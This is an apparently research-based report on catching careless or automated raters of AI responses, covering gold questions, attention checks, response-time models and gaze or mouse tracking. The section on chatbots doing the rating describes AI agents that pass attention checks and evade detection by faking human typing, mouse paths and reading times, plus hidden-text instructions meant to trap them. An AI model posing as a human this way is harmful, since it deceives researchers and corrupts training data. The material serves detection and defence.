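### Why a bonus test improves slowly

Liu and colleagues' main result is mathematical. It describes how much the test in their bonus scheme improves as the company increases n, the number of gold questions.

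If each rater's effort were fixed, the chance of failing a rater who is clearly above the cut-off would fall exponentially with the number of questions, n. If ten extra questions divided it by ten, another ten would divide it by ten again. But raters who want the bonus can adjust their effort to the test. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks, at best, in proportion to 1/√(n log n). When failures are rare, this variance is roughly the chance of failing. At that rate, going from 10 questions to 100 divides it by only about 4.5.

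The reason is that a longer test measures effort more precisely, so raters need a smaller safety margin. A rater well above the cut-off can put in slightly less effort and still be almost sure of the bonus. Raters therefore let their effort fall towards the cut-off, where luck still decides whether some of them get the bonus.

The company could respond by changing the cut-off or the bonus to keep raters working as hard as it wants. But a bonus motivates raters only if working slightly less would noticeably increase their risk of losing it, and a rater who is virtually certain to pass does not face that risk. The company therefore has to design the test so that even raters who work as hard as it wants have some chance of failing.

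An estimate based on n questions has a typical error proportional to 1/√n. Let x be the rater's margin above the cut-off, measured in units of that error. The chance of failing is roughly φ(x)/x, where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and is proportional to e^(−x²/2). Working slightly less raises the chance of failing in proportion to √n · φ(x). For the rater to stay at the desired effort, this increase times the value of the bonus must balance the effort saved, which does not depend on n. So φ(x) must shrink like 1/√n, which means x must grow like √(log n). The chance of failing therefore shrinks like 1/√(n log n).

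The result means that a good rater's bonus still depends partly on luck. Liu and colleagues assume that raters dislike risk, so the company has to pay them extra to accept it. Random clickers are still not hard to catch, since they score far below any sensible cut-off.

Real workers may be less calculating. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) hired 1,134 MTurk workers for a large labeling task. They randomly varied how accurate workers had to be for their work to be accepted, and also varied how much of this threshold workers could see. Workers did not adjust their quality to the threshold. Those above it carried on as usual, and those below it tended to leave.

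In Hata and colleagues' earlier data on image labeling, a worker's average quality on the first five tasks predicted their quality on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4%. If raters of AI responses behave the same way, gold questions are mainly useful for deciding whom to keep, and a developer can use fewer of them later. But the workers' tasks were mostly short and factual, such as checking whether an answer matched a picture. Comparing two long responses takes more effort, so raters have more to gain from being careless.

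### Raters learn to recognize checks

Gold questions are expensive to prepare, so developers reuse them, and this makes them easy to spot for raters who pool their records. Suppose 1,000 raters each judge 30 ordinary pairs and 10 gold questions. If the developer has 10,000 ordinary pairs and 100 gold questions, each ordinary pair appears three times and each gold question appears 100 times. No single rater would notice this difference, but it would be clear from their combined records.

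Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018), showed that colluding workers could exploit the limited size of the gold set to identify gold questions. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020), they described a browser plug-in that shares information through a server and warns workers when a question is probably gold. It still worked when the employer randomized the questions or generated them with a program. Workers who used it spent more time on the flagged questions but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work increased. Still, once raters know which questions are gold, their score on those questions no longer shows how carefully they answer the rest.

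Jonell and colleagues cite research showing that online workers watch for attention checks and can learn to pass them without concentrating on the rest of the task. They also describe an experiment by Berinsky, Margolis and Sances in which training made workers much more likely to pass instructional manipulation checks but did not improve their data. Using a reward model to select gold questions may help, because a developer can pick new ones from each batch instead of reusing a small set. Instructed items don't have this protection, since anyone who has seen a few will recognize the next one.

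According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman found social networks where members exchange advice on getting into paid surveys, and Facebook posts offering MTurk worker identities for sale. Many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad with little English.

### Warning people about checks

Earlier studies had mixed results on whether announcing the checks makes people more careful. Brühlmann and colleagues review several in which warnings helped, including one where they raised the pass rate by eight percentage points, and others that found no benefit.

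They then ran their own randomized test with 812 people on MTurk. One group saw a stern warning that the survey would catch careless participants and deny them credit. The warned group did no better than the unwarned group on any of nine measures of carelessness. Half the people who saw the warning spent eight seconds or less on that page, so many probably skipped it.

Another group had to type out the warning before continuing. Their answers were more consistent, with improvements of about a fifth of a standard deviation, but they did not fail significantly fewer attention checks. More of them also dropped out, with 229 finishing, compared with 289 and 294 in the other two groups. The typing may have made people more attentive or driven away those who would have been careless. Either effect would suit a developer who only wants good labels, but typing the warning took about five minutes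 on average, and the developer has to pay for that time.

Attention checks seem to have little effect on how people answer. Gummer and colleagues found that seeing an instructed item did not change how people behaved in the rest of a survey. Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018), in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, found no evidence of distortion in two studies with 816 people. Checks are therefore fairly safe to include, but including them does not in itself make raters more attentive.

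### When a chatbot does the rating

Raters who let an AI system do the work can pass most checks without reading anything. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that completes online surveys by itself. The agent passed nearly every attention check Westwood tried and never claimed to have done something impossible, such as visiting the moon.

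Such an agent looks attentive because the usual measures test for signs of human laziness. A language model processes the whole page, so it finds hidden instructions and rejects bogus claims. Westwood's agent answered consistently because it remembered its earlier answers and kept to an assigned age, education and income. It also waited for a realistic reading time before answering, moved the mouse like a person and typed one key at a time, with occasional mistakes, so response times and mouse traces would not necessarily reveal it.

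Gold questions chosen by a reward model are the items that model predicts with the most confidence, so another language model will probably give the same answers. A rater who copies a chatbot's choices could easily score higher than a careful person, and a developer who rewards high scores would then be selecting for chatbot use.

Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study, funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a human. On MTurk, it flagged about 16% of 400 responses. The flagged responses were poor, which suggested that they came from older, scripted bots, because chatbots that took the same survey outperformed humans on nearly every measure of quality. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial interest in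 the result and that outsiders could not test its detection tool.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because the team first gave its tests to 211 people in person. This showed that some tests meant to detect AI were just hard for humans. The researchers kept the five tests that worked best, none of which was a conventional attention check. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five, compared with 6% on Prolific, 19.6% on Qualtrics panels and 41% on MTurk. Some of these failures may come from people who pasted text or looked up answers rather than from autonomous agents.

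The tests that worked relied on differences between how people and AI systems complete a task. The most effective flagged text that appeared too quickly, too evenly or with too few keystrokes. Another used tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people. A third put instructions on the page in transparent text, which an AI agent reads but a person does not see.

Only some of these suit preference labeling. A rater who only clicks on a response leaves no typing to examine, unless the developer also asks for a written reason. Hidden text is more promising, because an AI agent may obey a hidden instruction to choose the clearly worse response. The instruction might also catch a person who copies the whole page into a chatbot and follows its advice.

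Real people who ask a chatbot for help may be a larger problem than fully automated raters. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that researchers should distinguish between people who use a chatbot for help, agents that complete a survey alone, and agents that maintain a false identity on a platform for months. They say that Prolific and CloudResearch track accounts over time, check devices and look for unusual patterns across surveys, which makes a long-lived fake account difficult to run. One author works for Prolific and another has advised it. These defences do much less against a real, verified person who asks a chatbot which response is better. Zhang and colleagues say that their own tests may miss people who use AI to improve their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study in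 which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but the figure suggests that outside help is much more common than fully automated participation.

The tests will also stop working if people learn what they are. Zhang and colleagues asked an expert who knew all of them to build an agent that could avoid detection. The typing, hidden-text and difficult-task tests never detected it, and the expert did not try to evade the remaining test, reCAPTCHA, because of its terms of use. The agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. At that price, cheating would be profitable only on surveys that paid more than about $46 for each hour a person would need to complete them. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests regularly so that nobody can prepare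 for them.

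## Does a fast answer mean a careless one?

Developers can log how long a rater spends on each comparison without giving the rater extra work. A very fast answer suggests that the rater did not read the responses, but people also answer quickly when the choice is obvious. Several recent methods therefore treat a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference and give it more influence over the reward model instead of less.

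### Minimum times

The simplest filter removes every label that took less than a fixed time, such as ten seconds, regardless of how long the text is. A careful rater who reads 200 words a minute needs only nine seconds for a 30-word exchange, so the filter would remove that label. It would keep a label from someone who waits eleven seconds on a 350-word comparison and then clicks at random.

A better filter scales the minimum time to the length of the text. A comparison with a 30-word prompt and two 160-word responses has 350 words, which take 105 seconds to read at 200 words a minute. A minimum of 70% of the expected time, as in the survey by Saravanos and colleagues, would be 74 seconds. A rater who reads everything at 300 words a minute finishes in 70 seconds and fails. Lowering the minimum to 35 seconds (600 words a minute) would pass this rater, but also anyone who skimmed for 40 seconds.

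Developers can also compare raters with themselves, for instance by removing a label if it took less than a third of the rater's usual time for texts of that length. This allows for differences in reading speed and catches occasional lapses, but it misses raters who never read the texts, because their usual time is already very short.

Here is what each filter would do to six raters on the 350-word comparison:

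| What the rater does | Time | Ten-second minimum | 74-second minimum | A third of own usual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything at 200 words a minute | 105 s | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Reads everything at 300 words a minute | 70 s | Keep | Remove | Keep |
| Reads at 200 words a minute, but stops 20 words into the second response because it answers a different question | 63 s | Keep | Remove | Keep |
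| Always clicks after about 15 seconds without reading | 15 s | Keep | Remove | Keep |
| Usually reads, but clicks at once this time | 5 s | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Looks at a phone for two minutes, then clicks without reading | 120 s | Keep | Keep | Keep |

The 74-second minimum removes two careful raters, and all three filters keep the distracted one. The word count can also overstate how much a rater has to read. Someone who ranks several answers to one prompt reads the prompt only once, and a chatbot user who wrote the prompt doesn't need to read it.

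In surveys, speed is a weak sign of carelessness. In the study by Saravanos and colleagues, at least six of the 27 fast finishers (22%) failed the logic check, compared with 5.5% of all participants, but the other 21 may all have passed. Their time check used the total time for the survey. A rater who clicks through a few comparisons and reads the rest would barely change that total, so developers need to time each comparison separately.

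### Why strong preferences can be quick

Psychologists have a well-tested explanation for fast answers that doesn't involve carelessness. In the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, a person choosing between A and B gathers evidence until there is enough to decide. The evidence starts at zero and moves up or down at random, with an average drift of v per unit of time. The person picks A when the evidence reaches an upper boundary, +a, or B when it reaches a lower one, −a.

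The drift v measures how strongly the person prefers A, and the boundary a measures how cautious the person is. If we count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, and the noise has a variance of one per unit of time, then:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean choice = tanh(av)

mean time = (a/v) tanh(av)

mean choice / mean time = v/a

The first line is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score gap of 2av. The drift-diffusion model therefore makes the same predictions about choices as standard reward modeling, and adds predictions about time. With a = 1, they look like this:

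| Strength of preference (v) | Chance of choosing A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

The last two rows show why response time could be useful. People choose A almost every time in both cases, so it would take many answers to tell a preference of 2 from a preference of 3 by choices alone. But people decide about 30% faster when the preference is 3.

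Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, built the first learning method of this kind for interactive systems. Their system repeatedly shows a person two options and has a limited total time to find the person's favorite. It divides the mean choice for each pair by the mean decision time and fits a linear model of the person's preferences to the ratios. In simulations, it made fewer mistakes than methods that used choices alone. Decision times helped mainly when preferences were strong, and on close choices they added little but did no harm.

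### What careless answers do to the ratio

The drift-diffusion model assumes that the person is considering the options throughout. When that is true, a pair with a = 1 and v = 0.5 has a mean choice of 0.46 and a mean time of 0.92. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time gives 0.50, the correct value of v/a.

If random clicks that take 0.05 units of time replace 10% of the answers, the mean choice falls to 0.416 and the mean time to 0.837, so the ratio stays near 0.50. Random clicks cancel out on average, so they add nothing to the sum of the choices, and fast ones add almost nothing to the total time. An estimate from choices alone would fall to 0.44. Even if half the answers were instant random clicks, the ratio would be 0.47, while choices alone would give 0.24.

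Slow careless answers distort the ratio much more than fast ones. Suppose 10% of the answers are random clicks made after a distraction of 5 units. The mean choice is again 0.416, but the mean time rises to 1.33, and the ratio drops to 0.31. The developer would have done better here to ignore the times. A minimum-time filter would keep these slow clicks and remove only the fast ones, which hardly affect the ratio.

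Fast clicks are harmless here only because they are random. If the 10% who click quickly all choose the longer response, and that response is B, the ratio falls to 0.38.

Impatience distorts the ratio in the other direction. A rater who reads but settles for less evidence has a lower boundary. With a = 0.5 and the same preference, v = 0.5, this rater picks A only 62% of the time and takes 0.24 units on average. The ratio is 1.0, so the hasty rater's preference appears twice as strong as the cautious rater's, although the hasty rater's choices are less reliable. Developers can't pool the times of different raters without adjusting for each rater's caution.

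Reading time causes a similar problem. Researchers usually split response time into decision time, when evidence builds up, and "non-decision time", which covers taking in the options. Li and colleagues assume that non-decision time is constant for each person. This is reasonable for pictures of snacks, but reading may take most of the time on a 350-word comparison. If a rater's preference is equally strong on two pairs (v = 0.5), but one takes 1 unit of time to read and the other takes 3, dividing by the total time gives 0.24 for the short pair and 0.12 for the long one. The preference on the long pair would look half as strong. Subtracting an estimated reading time would help, but raters also form a judgment as they read, so the two kinds of time overlap.

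### When each pair has only one label

A ratio of averages requires many answers to the same pair, and most preference datasets have only one. Dividing a single choice by its response time doesn't work, because a random click at time 0.05 would give +20 or −20 for a pair whose correct value is 0.5.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, instead train one model to predict how long a pair takes on average, and use it to train the reward model. The obvious way is to choose the reward gap r that minimizes the average of

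(choice − r · t̂)²

where t̂ is the predicted time. But any error in t̂ then passes straight into r. If the true gap is 0.5 and t̂ is 10% too high, r comes out at 0.45. Sawarni and colleagues add a correction that uses the observed time T and a rough first estimate of the gap, r̂, which they can get from choices alone:

(choice − (T − t̂) · r̂ − r · t̂)²

If t̂ and r̂ are both 10% too high, r now comes out at 0.505. The error is under 1% because it depends on the product of the two mistakes.

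The correction protects against a poor prediction of the average time, but it can't help when that average includes time people did not spend deciding. If 10% of answers follow a long distraction, even a perfect prediction of the average time leads back to 0.31. Sawarni and colleagues cap very long times, but they do so to make their proofs work, and they set the cap high.

All their tests used simulated choices and response times. In one, they drew 2,000 pairs and varied the boundary from 0.5 to 2.5. Compared with training on choices alone, their method cut the squared error of the estimated rewards from 13.1 to 9.3 at the lowest boundary and from 20.2 to 10.1 at the highest. The practical benefit was smaller, as the reward lost by picking the worse option fell by 15% and 18% respectively. They also tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of AI-generated images, using an existing reward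 model to supply the "true" preferences and the drift-diffusion model to generate the answers. The method again beat training on choices alone, but all the simulated response times followed the drift-diffusion model.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, rely on a weaker assumption. They use only the order of the response times, and assume that a faster answer indicates a stronger preference when the same rater judges texts of similar length. Their method groups labels by rater and text length, sorts each group from fastest to slowest, and trains the reward model to produce score gaps in the same order, with the largest gap for the fastest answer.

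For two labels, let s₁ be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one for the faster label, and s₂ the same gap for the slower label. Training maximizes

e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

The first factor is large when the faster label has the larger gap. The added 1 in each denominator makes both gaps greater than zero. For a group with a single label, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry likelihood.

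Fast careless clicks are much more harmful here than in the ratio of averages. A click at time 0.05 is faster than almost any real decision, so it goes to the top of the ranking as the strongest preference, and it points the wrong way half the time. Suppose a rater clicks at once on the worse response in one pair, then chooses the better response in another pair after reading both. The reward model already scores both pairs correctly, so s₁ = −1 and s₂ = 1. The table shows how strongly each method of training pushes the two gaps up (+) or down (−):

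| Training method | Push on the careless label's gap | Push on the careful label's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, ignoring time | +0.73 | +0.27 |
| ResponseRank, careless label faster | +0.91 | −0.40 |
| ResponseRank, careless label slower | +0.64 | +0.33 |

When a developer ranks labels by speed, a fast careless label makes the reward model learn the wrong answer more quickly and lower its estimate of how strong the careful judgment was. If the careless label is slower, for example because the rater was distracted, ranking does less harm than ignoring time. A developer who ranks labels therefore needs to remove fast clicks first, while slow ones are the greater risk for a developer who averages times.

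### What happened with real raters

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested their method on simulated data, with groups of labels that differed in speed. When the drift-diffusion model generated the answers, using response times raised accuracy from 76.3% to 77.7%. When they shuffled the times to remove any information, accuracy fell to 67.2%, so the possible loss was much larger than the gain.

They then turned to MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons of AI responses by 227 crowdworkers. Each comparison has four labels, and they picked one at random to imitate ordinary preference data. They compared times only within the same rater and one of eight length groups, and ranked labels in pairs to limit the damage from misleading times. They trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model 30 times with each signal of preference strength, and tested it on two versions of RewardBench:

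| Signal used to rank the labels | RewardBench (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley–Terry training) | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| Random order | 76.3 | 47.7 |
| Response time | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| Rater's own statement ("clear" or "slight") | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four raters | 80.0 | 55.6 |

Response time was no better than a random order, and both were clearly worse than ignoring strength altogether. On held-out MultiPref comparisons, the time-based model scored 72.4%, against 70.9% for ordinary training. But the random order scored 72.2%, so nearly all of the gain came from the ranking procedure and not from the times.

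The correlations help explain the result. For a typical rater, response time correlated at 0.47 with text length, but only −0.08 with agreement among the four raters. Raters were slightly faster on pairs where people agreed, as the drift-diffusion model predicts, but this correlation explains less than 1% of the variation. Comparing only texts of similar length weakened the correlation to −0.05, because longer texts also had slightly less agreement.

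Kaufmann and colleagues think the main problem was that the recorded time covered more than the choice between responses. MultiPref raters also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, stated how strong their preference was, and gave reasons. A rater who decided in seconds and then wrote a thoughtful explanation would therefore look undecided. Response times might be more useful on a page that asks for a single click.

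Carelessness may have contributed too. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked labels from all raters together, the model did worse on the held-out comparisons than with a random order. They suggest that some raters may be consistently fast and inaccurate, so the method wrongly treated their labels as strong preferences. They also suggest that it wrongly treated preferences about long texts as weak, which fits the result equally well.

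Real response times have improved predictions on a simpler task. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) trained language models to predict a new person's choices from a few examples of that person's earlier ones. They used data from 42 people, who each made 60 to 200 choices between pairs of foods. Adding response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar kinds of people from 58.1% to 60.5% with four examples, and from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16.

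In simulations, using response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar preferences from 69.4% to 87.5%, but lowered it for familiar ones from 92.5% to 90.5%. The theory behind the method avoids the problem of single fast clicks by averaging choices and times over many people with the same preferences, then dividing one average by the other. A developer with only one label per pair can't compute these averages.

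The four methods differ in how closely their tests resemble the rating of AI responses:

| Work | Whose choices and times | Differences between raters | Differences in text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Simulated, using models fitted to real people's choices and times | A separate model for each person | Not covered; constant non-decision time |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Simulated | One reward function for everyone | Mentioned as a possible influence on non-decision time, which they treat as known |
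| Kaufmann and colleagues | 227 real raters of AI text, plus simulations | Times compared only within one rater | Eight length groups |
| Sun and colleagues | 42 real people choosing food, plus simulations | Preferences inferred from each new person's or group's examples | No text to read |

None of these studies modeled careless answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers' response times could be unreliable because their focus varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable times. Response times failed to help only in the one test that used real raters of AI text, so developers have little reason yet to give fast labels extra weight.

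### What to record along with the time

A short response time can show that a rater did not read everything, since nobody reads 350 words in five seconds. The choice may still have been careful, because the first line of a response is sometimes enough to reject it. A long time is even less informative, since the rater may have been reading, struggling with a close decision, or away from the screen. Slow reading also doesn't guarantee a typical judgment, as slower readers tend to agree less with other raters.

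Fast answers are easier to interpret when the developer knows how hard each pair is. In the drift-diffusion model with a = 1, a rater takes about twice as long on a tie as on a pair with a preference of 2. Someone who clicks without reading takes equally long on both. A rater who is fast only on easy pairs is therefore probably attentive, while one who is just as fast on close pairs probably isn't. To tell which pairs are close, the developer needs several raters' labels on at least some pairs, or another estimate.

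Gold questions can provide a second test. Suppose a rater answers 20 of them unusually quickly. If 19 answers are correct, the rater was not clicking at random, and speed alone is no reason to discard the labels. If only 10 or 11 are correct, the rater's other fast labels are probably guesses too. Some of the gold questions should be hard, since raters who skim can still get easy ones right.

Both tests require more than one number per label. The developer should store an identifier for the rater, the number of words the rater had not seen before, and the time between the responses appearing and the rater's choice. Time spent on explanations and other questions should be stored separately. Recording whether the rater switched to another window also helps, because some distractions would otherwise look like careful thought.

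## What can gaze, mouse movement and other traces of reading show?

A response time doesn't show whether a rater was reading. Websites can also record what the rater did during that time, such as scrolling, clicking, moving the mouse or switching tabs. With extra equipment, researchers can record where the rater was looking.

### Clicks, scrolls and tab switches

Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011), in *Instrumenting the Crowd*, proposed judging crowdworkers by how they work as well as by what they submit. A script on the task page logged every click, key press, scroll, mouse movement and change of window. In their example of an image-tagging task, a lazy worker types two tags without pausing, while a conscientious one scrolls back to look at the image between tags.

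They tested the idea on three MTurk tasks:

| Task | Submissions | What they predicted from the log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticking the nouns in a list of 40 words | 185 | Whether the worker got at least 80% right | 83% of predictions correct (always guessing "yes" gives 63%) |
| Tagging four images | 114 | Whether two judges considered the work cheating | 93% correct (always guessing "no" gives 85%) |
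| Reading a passage and answering nine questions | 63 | Number of correct answers | Correlation of 0.26 |

The first result is partly an artifact. The boxes started empty and most of the words were not nouns, so the number of clicks was closely tied to the score. Without the clicks, accuracy fell to 78%. In the reading task, which is the most similar to comparing AI responses, the log explained only about 7% of the variation.

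The same people also appeared in both the training and the test data. Just 21 workers produced the 185 noun lists. When Rzeszotarski and Kittur added each worker's identity to their model's inputs, the correlation between predicted and actual scores rose from 0.33 to 0.89, so identity was far more useful for prediction than mouse movement.

Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues ran a harder test in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (2018). They logged the actions of 106 MTurk workers making 3,984 judgments of whether a web page was relevant to a search topic. About 66% of the judgments matched an expert's, so always guessing "correct" would be right about 66% of the time. A decision tree like the one from 2011 did worse, predicting whether a judgment was correct 61.5% of the time. A model based on the order of the worker's actions reached 68.8% on workers it had not seen before, about three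 points better than always guessing "correct".

Goyal and colleagues also used these predictions to weight workers' votes, which raised the accuracy of the combined labels from 64.9% to 72.0%. This gain is hard to explain, because about half the pages had only one label, and weighting can't change the result for those pages.

Both studies predicted whether labels were correct, which depends on skill as well as attention. A worker who reads a page carefully but misunderstands the topic will give a wrong label, even though the log suggests attention. An expert may recognize the page at once and label it correctly with little activity in the log.

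Logs are more informative when they reveal a specific shortcut. *Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms* (2020) describes a group of forecasters who looked only at ratings and a chart of the consensus, and often submitted exactly the consensus forecast. Their forecasts alone would not have shown whether they had copied the consensus or reached it independently.

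The same work points out that a forecaster who is inactive on the page may be idle or reading news articles in another tab. A rater who leaves the page might likewise be checking messages, asking a chatbot or looking up a fact. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed many factual errors, so a developer who penalized every tab switch would discourage the checking raters most need to do.

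### Which words raters look at

According to *AdSight* (2025), mouse movement is a reasonable proxy for gaze on search results pages, and recording it needs no special equipment. But on a page with two long responses, a rater can read a whole paragraph without moving the mouse.

To get around this, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred all the text. Moving the mouse over the page made a small area readable, so the mouse's path showed which words the rater could have read. They hired 300 people on Prolific to judge 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, with three raters per pair. The dataset is called PreferRead.

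In one example, a user asks what to mix into beef patties. One response claims that "the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is it's used as a weapon". A rater lingered over these words and still chose that response. The trace shows that the rater noticed the strange phrase, but not what they thought of it.

De Langis and colleagues compared pairs of raters who agreed on an item with pairs who did not:

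| Reading behavior | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Going back to a section | More common | Less common |
| Looping back and forth between the responses | Less common | More common |
| Time per word | 315 milliseconds | 338 milliseconds |
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% (no significant difference) |

Raters went back to at least one section in 54% of trials. They re-read the response they chose in 38% of cases and the rejected one in 25%, which suggests many were checking their choice before submitting it.

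These differences are too small to help with individual labels. With around 3,000 labels, the test statistics for re-reading and looping correspond to correlations of only about 0.06.

The difficulty of the pair could also explain much of the pattern. If two responses are about equally good, attentive raters will read slowly, go back and forth, and still disagree. De Langis and colleagues interpret looping as a sign of indecision. Similarly, *Privacy Attitudes toward Mouse-Tracking Paradata Collection* describes earlier survey research in which certain cursor patterns predicted that a respondent was having difficulty with a question. Raters did not re-read more when the two responses had similar meanings, which counts against difficulty as the explanation. But responses can cover the same points and still differ clearly in quality.

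If difficulty is the explanation, a developer who discards slow, looping raters will mostly lose labels on close pairs. Wu's experiments suggest that reward models learn the most from close pairs.

### Requiring raters to read everything

If a developer kept a label only when the rater had read at least 90% of the words, almost nobody in PreferRead would reliably pass. Raters covered 59% of the words in the average prompt and 55% of those in the responses. Part of the gap comes from short words like "the", because de Langis and colleagues counted a word only if the mouse stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. But raters also stopped early, with the skipped words concentrated near the ends of responses. They skipped more words in the rejected response (22 on average) than in the chosen one (16).

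Stopping early is often sensible. In the earlier 350-word comparison, the rater who stopped 20 words into the second response had read 210 words, or 60%, and had almost certainly made the right choice, but the rule would remove the label. A rater who dragged the mouse across all 350 words, spending 160 milliseconds on each, would pass after 56 seconds even without understanding anything.

The rule would remove the most labels where one response is obviously bad, and PreferRead gives no reason to expect more agreement among the remaining labels. Skimming may still do harm. Some raters skip text because the choice is obvious, which should go with more agreement, and others because they don't care, which should go with less. These two effects could cancel out, leaving the averages of 58% and 57%.

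A rater who stops halfway through a response has not judged a dangerous instruction or an invented reference at its end, but the reward model trains on the whole response as if the rater had judged all of it. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts. Another option is a gold question in which the only flaw is in the last sentence. This would catch raters whose early stopping leads to mistakes, without flagging those who stop only when they have seen enough.

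A very low minimum is easier to defend. De Langis and colleagues excluded the 1.9% of trials in which the rater had covered under 10% of the words. Even some of these may have been accidental clicks rather than inattention, because participants could not go back.

### Gaze and confidence

Eye trackers can follow a rater's attention without blurring the page. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (2026), Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 30 people in 1,800 comparisons of AI-generated images. After each choice, participants rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

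For most of a trial, people looked equally at the two images. In the final second, their gaze shifted towards the one they were about to choose, and by the time they decided, they were looking at it about 80% of the time.

The researchers then tried to predict which choices people would report making with high confidence. Predictions based on how often a person's gaze switched between the images were right 66% of the time, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing "not high". The advantage over response time looks smaller on a measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off. The chance of ranking a random high-confidence trial above a random uncertain one was 0.70 with gaze switches and 0.66 with response time.

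Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest giving confident judgments more weight in training, or filtering out uncertain ones. But confidence doesn't measure attention. A careful rater who faces two almost equally good images will look back and forth many times and report low confidence, while a careless rater may glance at each image once, click, and report high confidence. Giving more weight to labels made with fewer gaze switches would favor the careless rater.

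One participant reported high confidence on 59 of 60 trials, and the researchers left this person out of the prediction because the ratings hardly varied. They may have been unusually decisive or may have kept pressing the same key. A developer looking for careless raters would want to distinguish the two, but the experiment was not designed to do that. All participants were in a laboratory and had been encouraged to pay attention, so the data probably contain few examples of careless viewing.

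### Gaze predicted from the text

Some researchers have fed gaze information into the reward model itself. A reward model scores responses that nobody has read yet, so there are no recorded eye movements for it to use. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) therefore used a second model, trained on recordings of people reading other texts, to predict how long a typical reader would look at each word. Its method, GazeReward, gives these predictions to the reward model along with the text.

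*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) refined the method by spreading each word's predicted reading time over its neighbors, because people who read from left to right take in about 14 or 15 letters to the right of the point they are looking at, but only three or four to the left. Training determined how far the time should spread in each direction.

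Both teams measured pairwise accuracy, and these are their best results for an eight-billion-parameter model:

| Work | Dataset | Compared with | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | OASST1 | The same model without gaze | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | HelpSteer2 | The same model without gaze | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Lee and colleagues | OASST1 | GazeReward | 69.2% | 74.8% |
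| Lee and colleagues | HelpSteer2 | GazeReward | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Lee and colleagues | UltraFeedback | GazeReward | 65.7% | 74.2% |

The gains are large, but the models were weak without gaze. On HelpSteer2, the model without gaze was barely better than chance. On RewardBench, the OASST1 model improved from 50.9% to 58.5%, while the reward model that Afsharrad and colleagues trained on uncorrupted labels scored 84%. The test sets were also small, so the six-point gain on OASST1 is about 25 of 416 pairs. Adding gaze also adds trainable layers, and a comparison with the plain model can't separate the effect of the gaze data from that of the extra layers.

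The refined version's improvement may not come from imitating human reading either. Spreading the reading times equally in both directions gave 74.2% on OASST1, almost the same as the 74.8% for the uneven version. On HelpSteer2, training produced a wider spread to the left, the opposite of how people read English.

These methods predict gaze from the text alone, so they provide no evidence about whether a particular rater was reading. If ten people label the same pair, five carefully and five at random, all ten labels come with identical gaze features. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that such synthetic signals do not capture actual human attention.

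### Tracking raters at home

The eye tracker in the image study had an average error of 0.76 degrees. At a viewing distance of 60 centimeters, that is about 8 millimeters, or roughly the height of a line of text on a web page. This is accurate enough to tell which of two images someone is looking at, but barely enough to tell which line they are reading.

Most raters work at home and usually have only a webcam. De Langis and colleagues consider webcams unsuitable for tracking reading because their frame rate and calibration are too poor. A four-degree error would shift the estimated gaze by over 4 centimeters, or several lines of text. A webcam might still show which side of the screen the rater was facing, or that the rater had left the room.

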